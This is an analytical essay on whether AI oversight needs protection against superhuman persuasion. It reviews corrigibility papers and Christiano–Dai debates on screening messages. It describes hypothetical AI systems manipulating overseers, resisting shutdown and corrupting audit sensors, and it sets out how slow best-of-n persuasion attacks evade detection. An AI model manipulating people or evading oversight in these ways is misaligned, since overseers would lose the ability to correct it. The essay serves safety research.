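# Is human oversight of AI hollow unless overseers are protected from superhuman persuasion?

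## The argument and what it assumes

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people observe an AI system, judge what it does, and can correct or stop it. The overseer is the person or group whose judgment decides the matter, such as a programmer with a shutdown button, a safety team that reads a system's logs, or an official who rules on whether a company may release a model. Oversight matters because nobody yet knows how to build a capable AI system and be sure in advance that it has the right goals. If the goals turn out to be wrong, somebody has to notice and step in.

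Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, have argued for years about whether persuasion could undermine human oversight. Suppose an AI system could talk anyone into anything. It could then persuade an overseer to approve a dangerous plan, or to leave a system running that should be shut down. The overseer would still have the power to reject the plan or shut down the system, but the persuader would decide how that power was used. If that is right, an assistant that merely obeys its overseer is not safe enough, because it would in effect obey whoever last persuaded the overseer. The assistant must also protect the overseer from persuasion by other people and other AI systems.

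Set out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Oversight works through human judgment.
2. Some AI systems can move that judgment to any conclusion.
3. Those systems can reach the overseer.
4. A judgment that can be moved to any conclusion constrains nothing.
5. Only an aligned assistant can prevent this.

Therefore manipulation defence is necessary. Manipulation defence here means anything an assistant does to protect its overseer from manipulation by others, whether by warning, explaining, filtering or blocking. A guard is an AI system that does this for a person.

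Premises 1 to 4, if true, show that unprotected oversight is empty, but not what the protection should be. Premise 5 specifies the protection, and it is easy to doubt because an overseer might also rely on waiting periods, restricted channels or a second person's signature. Premises 2 and 3 are claims about what AI systems can do, now or later, and evidence can count for or against them. Premise 4 concerns what it means to constrain something.

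### Where judgment comes in

Premise 1 sounds obvious, but it helps to know which part of oversight a persuader attacks. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) defines a person's oversight of a system as effective if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to change what happens. Epistemic access is, roughly, knowing enough about the system and its situation. Fitting intentions are those that suit the role, so an overseer who can't be bothered to reduce a risk lacks them, even if the other three conditions are met.

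A persuader can undermine oversight without reducing the overseer's causal power, meaning their ability to intervene. An overseer who believes a false account of what the system is doing has lost epistemic access, and one who has come to think the job is pointless has lost fitting intentions. An audit that checks only whether a human can intervene would miss both problems. The paper also allows that different settings require different levels of access and power, so the same overseer can be effective in one job and not in another.

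Some safeguards work without anyone making a judgment at the time. A fixed spending limit on an AI agent's account, for example, blocks overspending whatever the agent argues. But somebody set the limit and somebody can lift it, so premise 1 still holds indirectly for such safeguards.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is communication that changes what someone believes or does, by good reasons or bad. Manipulation is one kind of persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes it from rational persuasion by how the influence works. Rational persuasion is open about its goals and offers evidence, and it succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation gets around that scrutiny by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting the facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts more weight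 on awareness. In its account, a manipulator influences people without their full awareness or understanding, whereas a rational persuader uses honest arguments, so that people authentically endorse what they come to believe. The report adds that manipulation could help AI systems evade oversight if people were losing control of them.

Both accounts fit a working definition of manipulation as persuasion that works by misleading people or exploiting their weaknesses, in ways they would reject if they understood them.

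The distinction matters because premises 2 and 4 are about persuasion of any kind, while the conclusion is about manipulation. This switch is mostly legitimate. If a system can convince the same person of a claim one day and of its opposite another day, at least one of those beliefs is false, and the person's scrutiny failed to catch it. So the power to persuade anyone of anything cannot consist of good arguments alone.

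Even if scrutiny failed, it is less clear that a guard could point to the manipulative message. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 forum post, suggests that a persuader will often not need to lie outright and can simply highlight some evidence and ignore the rest. Every sentence the overseer reads might then be true, in which case a guard that only checked facts would let them all through.

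### What corrigibility asks for

Whether an AI system owes its overseers protection from superhuman persuasion depends partly on the definition of corrigibility. A weakly corrigible system is disposed to accept correction, while a strongly corrigible one actively helps its overseers correct it.

The standard account comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, a workshop paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that works on the risks of advanced AI. Its starting point is an incentive. An agent that pursues some goal will usually achieve more of it by continuing to pursue it, so by default it has reason to resist anyone who wants to switch it off or give it a different goal. A corrigible agent, by contrast, must meet at least four conditions:

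1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself.

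Only condition 2 mentions manipulation, and it covers only the agent's own actions. If a rival company's chatbot convinces the programmers that their shutdown button is a nuisance they should never use, the agent can watch this happen and still comply with conditions 1 and 2. It has manipulated nobody, and it would still shut down if anyone gave the order.

Soares and colleagues include nothing explicit about manipulation by others, though conditions 3 and 4 could reasonably be extended to cover it. If a programmer's judgment counts as a safety measure, then manipulating the programmer breaks that measure, and the agent ought to repair the damage or at least report it. Likewise, if somebody persuades the programmers never to use the button, they have arguably lost the ability to correct the system. However, the paper's example of a safety measure is a button, and its comments on condition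 4 concern subsystems and successor agents.

The paper's mathematics suggests that the gap runs deeper than wording. In its model the agent acts once, the programmers press the button or do not, and the agent acts again. The agent receives its ordinary utility if nobody presses, and a separate payoff for shutting down if somebody does. Now give the agent a manipulative option that costs something but lowers the chance of a press by some amount δ. The agent prefers to manipulate whenever

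δ × (value of carrying on − payoff for shutting down) > expected cost of manipulating.

If the shutdown payoff is too low, the agent gains by talking the programmers out of pressing. If the payoff is too high, the inequality flips and the agent gains by tricking them into pressing. The simplest repair is to set the payoff equal to the best the agent could get by carrying on, so that the agent is indifferent to the button. (Soares and colleagues did not regard this as a full solution, and said that they knew of none.)

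Indifference removes the agent's reason to manipulate its programmers, but also any reason to protect them from manipulation by others. Carey and Everitt (2023) reviewed this line of work in *Human Control* and reached a similar conclusion. They found that utility-indifferent agents may have no incentive to ensure that they receive correct instructions, and that a later refinement still gives the agent no incentive to inform the human properly.

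The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2017), in an essay also titled *Corrigibility*, instead began with a list of what an AI system should help its user do, including find out whether they built the right AI and correct any mistakes, stay informed about the AI's behavior, make better decisions, clarify their preferences, and acquire resources and remain "in effective control of them". Christiano said he was using "corrigibility" in the "broadest possible sense", as opposed to narrow behaviors like respecting an off switch.

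This list also omits manipulation by outsiders, but it is hard to see how an assistant could deliver what is on the list while ignoring such manipulation. A user whom a stranger's AI has talked into signing over a company is no longer in effective control of it, and a user who relies on planted falsehoods is not deciding better. Defending users against manipulation seems to follow from the goals, even though Christiano did not write it down as a duty.

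Both accounts are still in use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines a corrigible system as one that cooperates with corrective interventions, citing the 2015 paper, "or more generally" one that helps to inform people and keep them in control, citing Christiano. Whether a corrigible system must help defend people against manipulation depends on which half of that definition is used. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) goes further than either half and would give the system a single aim, the human's power to understand, guide, modify and control it. Under that proposal, losing any of this power would count against the system's aim whoever caused the loss, so the system would have reason to protect the overseer's judgment from attack.

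Carey and Everitt come closest to formalizing the duty. They study a single decision about whether to shut an agent down, and call the agent "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient, is cautious and ensures vigilance. Obedience means that the agent shuts down when told to. Caution means that shutting it down never does harm on balance. Vigilance means that the human asks for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse in expectation than stopping it. They prove that such an agent is beneficial, meaning that the human's expected utility is at least zero. The proof has two cases. If continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant human asks for shutdown, the obedient agent stops, and caution guarantees that stopping does no harm on balance. If the human lets the agent continue, vigilance guarantees that continuing is at least as good in expectation as stopping would have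 been.

Vigilance is a property of the human, and the definition requires it regardless of who undermines it. If a third party talks the human out of a necessary shutdown, the agent has failed the requirement, even if the agent itself said nothing misleading. In that sense, the definition already includes defence against outsiders.

This result covers only the shutdown of one agent, not oversight in general. An agent could also meet the requirement without protecting anyone, by never doing anything that needs stopping. Carey and Everitt point out that the definition would even permit an agent to manipulate the human into vigilance, provided the good it did elsewhere outweighed the harm.

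### The any-belief condition

Stuart Armstrong gave a compact formal version of premise 4 in the comments under his short blog post *Hacking humans* (2017). The post distinguishes several things people mean when they speak of an AI "hacking" a person. The AI might get the person to do one specific thing, change the person's values, or overwhelm the person's independence altogether. Armstrong also co-wrote the 2015 corrigibility paper.

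A commenter, Dagon, asked whether an AI would be much different from a very charismatic human. Armstrong replied that people often tell acceptable persuasion from unacceptable persuasion by how well it works. A quiet, rational twenty-minute chat is fine, but keeping someone awake for twenty days while repeating the same message is brainwashing. The danger, Armstrong said, is that an AI might get results like those of brainwashing using only a quiet, rational chat. Dagon was not satisfied and suspected that this answer relied on an unstated principle about human agency. Dagon pointed out that university also changes students' beliefs, and asked under what conditions that is bad.

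Armstrong argued that if an AI can convince any human of any belief under condition C, then C is not sufficient to constrain the AI's power, and the process is unlikely to track the truth.

C stands for the terms of contact, such as text only, a one-hour limit, or a colleague in the room. The unstated reasoning is that a person's agreement is evidence for a claim only to the extent that they would be less likely to agree if it were false. If the AI picks the claim and always persuades them, they will agree whether or not it is true. Their agreement is then evidence of what the AI chose to argue for, but not of whether it is true.

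The condition is about what an AI *can* do, so it covers even an honest system that uses this power only to argue for truths. Its overseer would hold very accurate beliefs, but that accuracy would come from the system's honesty, and the overseer's check would add nothing to it. The condition is also relative to C. A system that can convince anyone of anything in a month of private conversation may fail to do so in one page of text, so changing the terms of contact is a possible alternative to the guard in premise 5.

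Armstrong also called this a sufficient condition for C being inadequate, "but not a necessary one." An AI could escape control with much less than the power to instill every belief. To get a bad plan past an overseer, it only needs to convince them that the plan is fine.

The 2026 forum post on misaligned AIs makes this weaker case. It argues that powerful AI systems could persuade most people to do something slightly crazy, though its author doubts that they will persuade people that 1 + 1 = 3, or that they would need to. The post tells the story of a politician whose AI tries to get a longtime adviser out of the way. Over a month, the chief of staff remarks that the adviser has hardly been around. A think tank report appears with graphs of the adviser's bad calls. Constituents' emails, some synthetic, call for action on the issue the adviser said to ignore. When the politician asks for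 the evidence on the other side, the AI supplies the weakest of it.

The story is weak evidence for premise 2 because it is a hypothetical scenario that assumes misaligned systems, possible collusion between them and no countermeasures. It is more useful for premise 3, because most of the campaign reaches its target through staff, reports and the inbox, and very little through conversation with the AI. An overseer who refused to talk to the suspect system would still receive the message.

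### Between sound oversight and none

If the realistic danger is a persuader that succeeds often but not always, premise 4 no longer applies as written. A hypothetical example illustrates what would happen to oversight in that case.

Suppose an overseer reviews plans from an AI system and, without persuasion, stops 90% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. A persuader then reverses a share *s* of the stops on bad plans, but doesn't change decisions about good plans. The last column below gives the likelihood ratio of an approval, which is how many times more likely a good plan is to be approved than a bad one.

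| Share of stops reversed (*s*) | Bad plans stopped | Bad plans approved | Likelihood ratio of an approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| 0.3 | 63% | 37% | 2.4 |
| 0.65 | 31.5% | 68.5% | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0.9 |

At *s* = 1 the overseer stops no bad plans, and an approval is very slight evidence that a plan is bad, because the only plans the overseer still stops are good ones. An approval carries no information at *s* = 8/9, where good and bad plans each have a 10% chance of being stopped. Oversight is hollow only at this extreme, and at lower values of *s* it is degraded. If the persuader succeeds three times in ten, nearly four times as many bad plans get through, but the overseer still blocks most bad plans and an approval is still some evidence that a plan is good.

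The table treats all bad plans alike, but a persuader can target the catastrophic ones, and this supports the original argument. Suppose 10 of every 100 bad plans are catastrophic, and the overseer would have stopped 9 of those. If the persuader reverses only those 9 stops, a tenth of the 90 stops on bad plans, the overseer still blocks 81% of bad plans and the likelihood ratio is 4.7, but every catastrophic plan goes ahead. Averages like these can look healthy even when oversight is hollow for the most dangerous plans.

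### Three senses of "necessity"

The argument's conclusion can mean at least three things, so people who disagree about it may have different meanings in mind.

The argument may be that corrigibility, by definition, includes defence against manipulation. This is false on the explicit text of the 2015 conditions, but it seems true on Christiano's list. On Carey and Everitt's definition it is true of shutdown, except for an agent that never needs to be stopped. Developers who promise a corrigible system can use a definition to work out what they have committed to, but not whether a system without the defence would be dangerous.

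The claim may instead be about information: without protection, an overseer's approvals and corrections carry none. Premise 4 supports this reading, and the word "hollow" suggests it. This reading requires the extreme form of superhuman persuasion, the power to persuade anyone of anything, or something very near it on the decisions that matter. It also establishes only that the overseer needs *some* protection. Concluding that the overseer needs an AI guard requires premise 5 and an unlisted assumption, that somebody can build an assistant trustworthy enough for the job without first relying on the oversight it is supposed to protect. The guard must also be able to recognise manipulation. Christiano's answer is the parity claim, that a defender as capable as the attacker can spot a manipulative message about as well as the attacker can write one.

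The claim may instead be that defence becomes necessary once persuaders pass some threshold of ability, and is merely useful below it. This is the most modest of the three claims and the easiest to test. The threshold depends on what the overseer is for. In the invented example, an institution that wants good plans to be at least three times as likely as bad ones to win approval can tolerate a persuader who reverses at most 22% of its correct stops. If twice as likely is enough, it can tolerate up to 39%. Real overseers also differ in how easily they change their minds and whether they can check what they hear, so a level of persuasive skill that is tolerable around an engineer with access to the logs may be far too high around a member of the public with only a phone.

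## Christiano and Dai on screening every message

The parity claim comes from a 2021 exchange between Christiano and Wei Dai about how people could protect themselves from AI persuaders. It took place in the comments under *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, in which Christiano imagined how a fairly competent society might still lose control of AI. Dai is a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and digital currency, and a long-standing contributor to AI safety (Forethought, *Could AI help solve philosophy*).

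In the story, AI systems come to run factories, investments and armies. People no longer understand the work, so they judge it by results, and each time they discover a fraud, they add sensors and audits to catch the next one. Eventually the AI systems corrupt the sensors as well, and people lose control without receiving any report of trouble.

Dai asked why propaganda plays no part in this collapse, and what would stop nations, political factions and individuals from bombarding each other with AI-made persuasion until everyone went "collectively insane". Christiano answered that the AI systems in the story are still aligned enough to defend people. He added that by the time AI could cause that kind of trouble, most people would never come into contact with adversarial content, meaning content designed to work against its reader.

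Dai asked how people could screen every message without retreating into an "info bubble" of trusted humans and AIs and blocking everyone else. Dai feared that "AI-powered memetic warfare", a contest between ideas that AI systems have optimised to spread, would ruin most people's ability to reason their way to philosophical truth. People might also be swayed by AI advisers that were extremely convincing but could not do such reasoning themselves. These concerns are much broader than the risk of an engineer being talked out of pressing a button.

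### Reading less and making senders pay

Christiano's defence begins with people not reading most of what they are sent. In this future, messages from strangers go unread because there is so much communication that nobody could publish an email address and look at whatever arrives. Christiano thought this was already roughly true in 2021. Attackers usually can't force someone to see information, just as they usually can't shoot them. Christiano pointed out that people today rarely deal with wholly unregulated physical objects. Somebody is normally liable for what an object does, and somebody is watching, yet few people would describe this as living in a bubble.

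Ignoring strangers protects an overseer less than it protects a private citizen. A safety team has to read the logs of the system it is checking, and an official has to read the developer's case for releasing a model. The politician in the 2026 forum post received most of the campaign through staff and colleagues rather than strangers.

For the messages that people do read, Christiano proposed that an AI system usually screen each one first and tell the recipient what effect the sender intended, so that the recipient could skip it or read it with that in mind. If a message made a false claim, or a true statement from which the reader would predictably draw a false conclusion, the AI would explain the likely error. If it contained a threat, the AI would help the reader follow their preferred policy on threats.

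People who wanted Christiano's attention would also normally put down a deposit or accept legal liability for certain harms, with harm defined as what the recipient would judge harmful on reflection. Attackers would then risk a penalty even if the defender recognised attacks only afterwards, or only occasionally.

A little arithmetic shows where this would work. Say that a manipulative message succeeds with probability *q* and is then worth *G* to the sender, and that someone eventually recognises it with probability *p*, in which case the sender forfeits a deposit *D*. Sending it pays only if

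*q* × *G* > *p* × *D*.

In an invented example, if a fraudulent message has a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of being recognized as fraud, a deposit of just over $200 makes a $1,000 fraud unprofitable. But if an overseer's approval is worth $10 million to the sender, the deposit has to exceed $2 million per message at the same odds. An honest employee trying to warn the same overseer could not afford that. Taking the deposit also doesn't help if the overseer has already made an irreversible decision, and an AI system that expects to escape human control may not care about losing the money. Deposits look promising against scams and bulk propaganda, but much weaker against the few attacks that matter most for oversight.

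Christiano did not want people to rely on a closed circle. He thought the important choice was whether to trust other humans on the grounds that they aren't smart enough to mount an attack, for example because they lack good AI advisers. That didn't sound like a good idea to him, and the proposal did not depend on it. An absolute notion of trust also seemed unnecessary to him.

The proposal accepts that some people will be badly protected. Christiano expected people to vary in how careful they were, just as computer systems vary in how secure they are, and hoped that society would make good habits easy. Those most easily manipulated would in some sense "drop out" of influencing the future during the transition, though many might return later, for instance through states that still cared about their welfare. Whether oversight survives this depends on who drops out. A society could perhaps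 cope if some private investors dropped out, but it would be in much more trouble if the people running its AI regulator did.

Christiano thought the problem "may be too hard for civilization to cope with", though it did not seem particularly hard to him in principle, and he compared the situation to cybersecurity. Organisations often know how to secure a computer system and still fail to do it, because security costs money and one neglected machine can be enough to let an attacker in. If Christiano is right, a workable defence against persuasion could exist and overseers could still go without it.

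### Parity between attacker and defender

Dai thought the whole proposal depended on the screening and doubted that it could work. Christiano thought the screening was only the smaller part of the proposal, but defended it with the parity claim.

Suppose a manipulator sends Paul a message because it predicts that reading it will very likely make him do what the manipulator wants, for a reason he would not endorse. A defender of similar ability can make the same prediction, and so has grounds to block the message, add a warning or adjust for its effect. The argument is clearest when the manipulator generates many messages, predicts how each would affect Paul, and sends the most effective one. An equally sophisticated defender who looks at that message will predict the same effect.

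Christiano added a "big caveat" that the defender is in what security writers call the position of the interior, where it has to guard against every attack because the attacker needs only one to succeed. If a guard catches 99% of 1,000 manipulative messages, ten still reach the overseer. Christiano thought structural advantages would partly make up for this, such as the attacker losing its deposits on the 990 messages that are caught.

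Even if the defender can predict Paul as well as the attacker can, as the parity claim holds, the defender has another disadvantage. The attacker only needs to predict what Paul will do, while the defender also needs to know whether Paul would be right to do it. An honest and decisive safety report might raise the chance that an overseer approves a system from 20% to 80%, but a dishonest one might do the same. A guard that flagged every message with a large effect would flag the best evidence along with the worst, so the defender must also be able to tell good reasons from bad ones.

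A guard could match the attacker's ability exactly and still fail to warn its overseer effectively if the overseer cannot follow its explanation. In Christiano's own story, AI watchdogs can for a while explain to people why a particular change is dangerous, and people act on the explanations. Later the world becomes too complicated, and people cannot distinguish real warnings from bogus ones. AI auditors trained to be sceptical always report a problem, but never one they can demonstrate in terms a human would understand.

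The parity claim can at least be tested. *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI* proposes training one AI to deceive people, using another to analyse its successes, and a third to detect such deception in future. The post describes persuasion as an easy setting for trying this, and says it is hard to know in advance how well it would work. Researchers have since begun testing AI helpers for people facing an AI persuader.

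### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano had relied on a similar symmetry two years earlier in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), which asks whether people would keep their share of influence over the future if some powerful AI systems did not share their goals. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to gain influence, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains about as much. The humans' influence should also be flexible, meaning that they can use it for whatever they later decide they want.

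The post takes its central example from an argument by Jessica Taylor, in which unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, then the AI is in the same position as any one group. All 100 parties should therefore finish with equal shares, which leaves humans as a whole with 99%. The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory, where a proof can show that one player is no worse off than another because the first could adopt the second's strategy. Here, the aligned AI has to be as good at finding plans as the unaligned one, but it doesn't have to spy on it.

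The parity claim and strategy stealing both say that an aligned system can match an unaligned system of equal ability, the first in recognising a message and the second in a whole contest for influence. Strategy stealing also needs something like the parity claim, because only a defence against persuasion would put the two sides on equal terms. An unaligned AI that answers to nobody has no human owner for its rivals to persuade, whereas the AI systems of all 99 human groups do. If persuaders took 1% of the humans' remaining resources each year and the humans won nothing back, the human share would fall from 99% to about 60% in fifty years, even if the groups' AI systems were just as good as the unaligned AI at investing or fighting.

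In the comments on the post, Christiano and Dai discussed vulnerability to persuasion as part of a more general worry about human mistakes. Christiano was particularly concerned that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, and counted this as another way for strategy stealing to fail. Dai saw a deeper problem in that a corrigible assistant that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than an AI that understands the user's goals and plans directly for them, especially if unaligned AIs can exploit the mistakes. Dai compared the user to someone playing chess against a superhuman AI. The player can see that the opponent is getting the better position, but can only respond by handing every move to an AI of their own.

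Christiano responded that a corrigible assistant does not need narrow orders. Instead of coming up with a plan, such as starting a car company, a user can ask the assistant to acquire flexible influence and keep the user in control of it. Christiano also explained that corrigibility was about what the user would prefer on reflection. Dai and others in the thread found this confusing, since what people would want after reflection may differ a great deal from what they want now. But the focus on reflective preferences gives an assistant a reason to discount a wish that an attacker has planted. The 2021 exchange contains a small model of this idea.

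The symmetry could also fail without manipulation. In a later talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that even if alignment were solved and human labour no longer mattered, good values might lose out to "locust-like" ones that pursue growth and power for their own sake. In that case, people protected from persuasion would keep their judgment but might still lose their influence.

### A model of distorted judgment

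Dai asked how an assistant could calculate the extent to which a message leads someone away from idealised deliberation, the reasoning a person would go through with enough time, information and freedom from interference. Christiano replied with a deliberately simple case, which has three quantities:

- X is the judgment that the person would reach by idealised deliberation. Nobody can observe it.
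- X′ is the judgment that the person actually reaches, after talking to other people and reading what they send.
- X″ is the assistant's best estimate of X after it has seen X′. The assistant acts on this.

An attacker sends a message M, hoping to distort X′ and, through it, X″. Christiano claimed that if the assistant knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker cannot push X″ in any direction that the attacker can predict.

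Christiano called this easy to derive, and it takes only a few lines. Write A for everything the attacker knows. The assistant knows A as well, sees M and X′, and sets X″ equal to the expected value of X given all of this. The attacker now tries to forecast X″. A forecast of a better-informed forecast is just one's own forecast, a rule that statisticians call the law of iterated expectations, so

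E[X″ | A, M] = E[X | A, M].

The attacker chose M using only A, perhaps with some random choices. Sending M also doesn't alter what idealised deliberation would have concluded. M therefore adds nothing to A as evidence about X, and

E[X | A, M] = E[X | A].

The last expression does not contain M. The attacker expects the same X″ whichever message they send.

In an invented example, X has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and X′ differs from X by ordinary human error, which also has a standard deviation of 1. Without an attack, the assistant's best estimate of X is half of X′. If a message raises X′ by 3, an assistant that doesn't know about the message will raise its estimate by 1.5. An assistant that understands the message will subtract the 3 first and reach the same estimate as it would have without the message.

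Real messages affect people less uniformly. If the shift averages 3 with a standard deviation of 2, the assistant subtracts 3 and gives what remains a weight of one sixth instead of one half. The attacker still can't push the estimate in a chosen direction, but the assistant learns much less from its overseer. Christiano said that a message with a predictable effect on X′ makes X′ less informative about X. A constant shift of known size is an exception, because the assistant can subtract it without losing information.

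At the extreme, the message convinces the person regardless of the truth, which is Armstrong's any-belief condition again. X′ then carries no information, so the assistant ignores it and X″ is whatever the assistant would have believed anyway. The attacker has failed to steer the assistant but has made the overseer's judgment worthless, which may be enough. If a dangerous system keeps running unless a credible overseer objects, discrediting the objection has the same effect as persuading the overseer not to object. If the rule were instead that the system stops unless a credible overseer approves, the same attack would stop the system.

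The model also protects the assistant's estimate but not the person, who is still persuaded. An assistant that acted on its estimate might refuse an instruction on the grounds that an attacker had caused the person to give it, which looks a lot like the disobedience that corrigibility was supposed to rule out. Christiano acknowledged three complications. One was that an assistant's deference would be quite different from merely treating human judgment as evidence. Another was that nobody has a definition of the real idealised process. The last was that other people's behaviour also provides evidence about X, and an attacker may know things about those people that the defender does not. He came to think this last complication was the source of Dai's worry.

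### A friend with a hidden aim

As a hard case, Dai imagined telling an AI assistant to talk to Christiano in Dai's name, perhaps over a very long period, to maximise the chance that Christiano would adopt some religion, ideology or moral theory and spread it to friends. The AI would also try to avoid setting off Christiano's filters. Every message would look like part of a normal human conversation about ethics. Some might contain philosophical errors that neither Christiano nor Christiano's assistant could detect. Dai asked for an example of one sentence that Christiano's assistant might say on seeing such a message.

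The case applies to oversight. A colleague might spend many months discussing with an overseer whether it is wrong to shut down an AI system that objects. This is a real philosophical question, and an honest or a dishonest colleague might well change the overseer's mind. An overseer who had come to regard shutdown as a serious wrong would be slower to order it.

In Christiano's simple version of the attack, the attacker samples several things that a human might plausibly say next and sends whichever pushes the target furthest towards the desired conclusion. Each message is natural on its own, but over a long conversation the small pushes add up and lead the target to a conclusion that honest conversation would not have.

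For example, suppose a natural message shifts the target's belief by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. For each message, the attacker generates ten natural candidates and sends the one that shifts belief furthest in the direction the attacker wants. The best of ten produces an average shift of about 1.54, so after 20 messages the target's belief has moved by about 31. An honest conversation of the same length would typically move it by about 4.5, in a random direction.

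If the assistant can measure each shift as accurately as the attacker, it will soon notice the drift. Four of the attacker's messages should produce a total drift of about 6.2. The total drift after four honest messages has a standard deviation of 2, so 6.2 is about 3 standard deviations from zero. Honest conversation would drift that far in that direction only about once in 700 times. Christiano made the same point without numbers. He said the assistant would not know at first whether it was seeing chance or manipulation, but after a few instances it would see that the errors kept going the same way and that further messages of this kind would be particularly harmful.

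A patient attacker can move the target further. Choosing the best of only two messages gives an average shift of 0.56, so the drift takes about 28 messages to reach 3 standard errors. By then the target has moved about 16 on the belief scale, compared with about 6 under the more aggressive attack. Dai's attacker would have good reason to go slowly, because it had a very long time and was trying to avoid detection.

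Christiano raised the more serious difficulty. The calculation assumes that honest conversation wouldn't move people in either direction on average. But if the conclusion is right, honest conversation should move people towards it, so a steady drift could simply be learning. A defender might be able to tell which of two messages was more persuasive and still not know whether the one that arrived was *surprisingly* persuasive, because the defender never saw the nine weaker candidates that the attacker rejected.

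The same example can show how much this matters. Let the assistant's best guess still be that honest messages shift belief by 0 on average, but let it be unsure about that average, with a standard deviation of *u*. After *n* messages the attacker's drift stands about

1.54 ÷ √(*u*² + 1/*n*)

standard deviations from what the assistant expected. The table gives the number of best-of-ten messages it takes for this to reach 3.

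| Uncertainty about where honest discussion leads (*u*) | Messages before the drift reaches 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 77 |
| 1 | Never |

In the last row, the drift levels off at about 1.5 standard deviations however long the conversation goes on. With more messages, the assistant can estimate more precisely how fast the person's belief is moving, but the messages contain no information about how fast it should move.

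Christiano thought this could happen only when the right conclusion depended on something that other humans knew and the person and their assistant did not, or when the assistant had good reason to defer to a process involving those other humans. Neither condition need hold for many of an overseer's questions, such as whether a system copied itself to another server, because the assistant can examine the evidence directly. The conditions are much more likely to hold for questions about what is right, where people learn from one another and have no answer to check against.

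An assistant could try to reconstruct the nine missing messages by modelling the friend and generating what they might naturally have said. Dai had already considered this and disliked its consequences.

### Who steers moral progress

Dai guessed that a filter might work by having Christiano's assistant model what an uncompromised Dai would say and flag anything outside that model or near its edges. Christiano replied that this was not the plan, and that it would be better to look directly at a message's effects than to estimate whether the speaker was malicious. But he later agreed that for the long conversation about ethics the proposal would "look a lot like" Dai's version, except that the defender might be able to object to what was wrong with a message instead of declaring the speaker compromised.

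People change their minds naturally, so the model would have to predict that too. Dai imagined reaching an unexpected moral conclusion and wanting to tell Christiano about it. Dai's own assistant might warn that this would make Christiano's assistant more suspicious and more likely to block Dai. Dai would then have an incentive to say only what the filters expected. Dai feared that if everyone faced that incentive, the filters' expectations would do more to shape moral progress than people's own thinking.

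The problem could then become self-sustaining. To repair a bad filter, people would have to discuss what was wrong with it, but anyone proposing a change might be trying to weaken it as part of an attack. People would have trouble telling reformers from manipulators when the filter meant to help them do so was itself in dispute.

Better models might reduce the danger, but only if people could tell that they were better. Dai's post *Some thoughts on metaphilosophy* discusses what it would mean to understand philosophical reasoning. A commenter suggested building a series of models of philosophy and checking them against each other and against protected human reasoning. Dai replied that errors would be easy to miss because people wouldn't know to test for them. The models could fail on entire classes of philosophical problems that nobody had yet thought of. A message filter built on such a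 model would treat the first person to raise one of those problems as an anomaly.

Christiano replied that this kind of deliberation could wait. The story covers a short period of calendar time, and people in it are mainly trying to get through very rapid technological change. They can tell their assistants not to treat untrusted data as evidence about what is good, and return to the hard moral questions once the danger has passed. Christiano then split Dai's concern into two questions. The first was whether people would really put collaborative moral reasoning on hold, or would keep arguing on the internet and tell their assistants not to interfere. The second was whether communities could recover their trust in each other afterwards. The first question worried Christiano more.

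Christiano's reply drew on a broader plan to separate deliberation from competition. AI systems would earn money, fight wars and keep people safe, while people took their time deciding what they wanted. Persuasion does not fit this division well, because the same conversation can be a way of both learning from someone and manipulating them. Christiano suggested that groups might deliberate apart for a long time before meeting again, or agree early on not to use certain kinds of manipulation. Either could fail, since a group might turn hostile while apart. Christiano expected the result to be messy and admitted having no clean answer.

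The two also put rough numbers on their disagreement. Dai thought that failures to deliberate correctly, including people being persuaded by bad ideas and then locking them in, would probably destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed a loss of about 10% from failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% from harder ones. Neither derived these figures from evidence, but Christiano's lower guess was still high enough for him to rate the problem as comparable in importance to AI alignment.

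Postponement helps overseers less than it helps philosophers. A regulator cannot wait until the end of the transition to decide whether a model is safe to release, because that decision is part of the transition. Some of the regulator's questions are factual, and a capable assistant could check the claims involved. But the regulator must also decide how much risk the public should bear and whether an AI system's own interests should count. A persuader who could not falsify the safety tests could still try to sway the regulator on those two questions.

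## Shah and Dai on how much the danger matters

Christiano thought that failures of deliberation might matter about as much as AI alignment. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, rated AI persuasion far lower when he debated it with Dai later in 2021. Their dispute over whether manipulation defence deserves priority is the clearest one because both gave numbers and Shah explained his.

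Shah and Dai debated in the comments on a post by Stuart Armstrong, who had argued that a powerful AI system could not be safe unless it was aligned with human values. Shah thought the system only needed to behave like a well-motivated personal assistant, who knows a fair amount about what the employer wants and asks about the rest. He expected any problems with this approach to be unlikely, to go away if the system deferred to the human, or not to matter much.

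Dai replied with cases where deferring might not help. In the first, a friend sends Dai a new moral argument relevant to a decision Dai is about to make. A hostile AI may have compromised the friend and may now be trying to do the same to Dai. Shah answered that Dai's assistant should warn Dai about the friend, make sure Dai understood the consequences, and then do whatever Dai decided. Dai thought this would go badly unless assistants could tell well-intentioned philosophy from philosophy optimised to persuade. Otherwise, Dai expected incautious people to read such messages and fall for them, and cautious people to discard them and lose the ability to discuss philosophy with anyone else.

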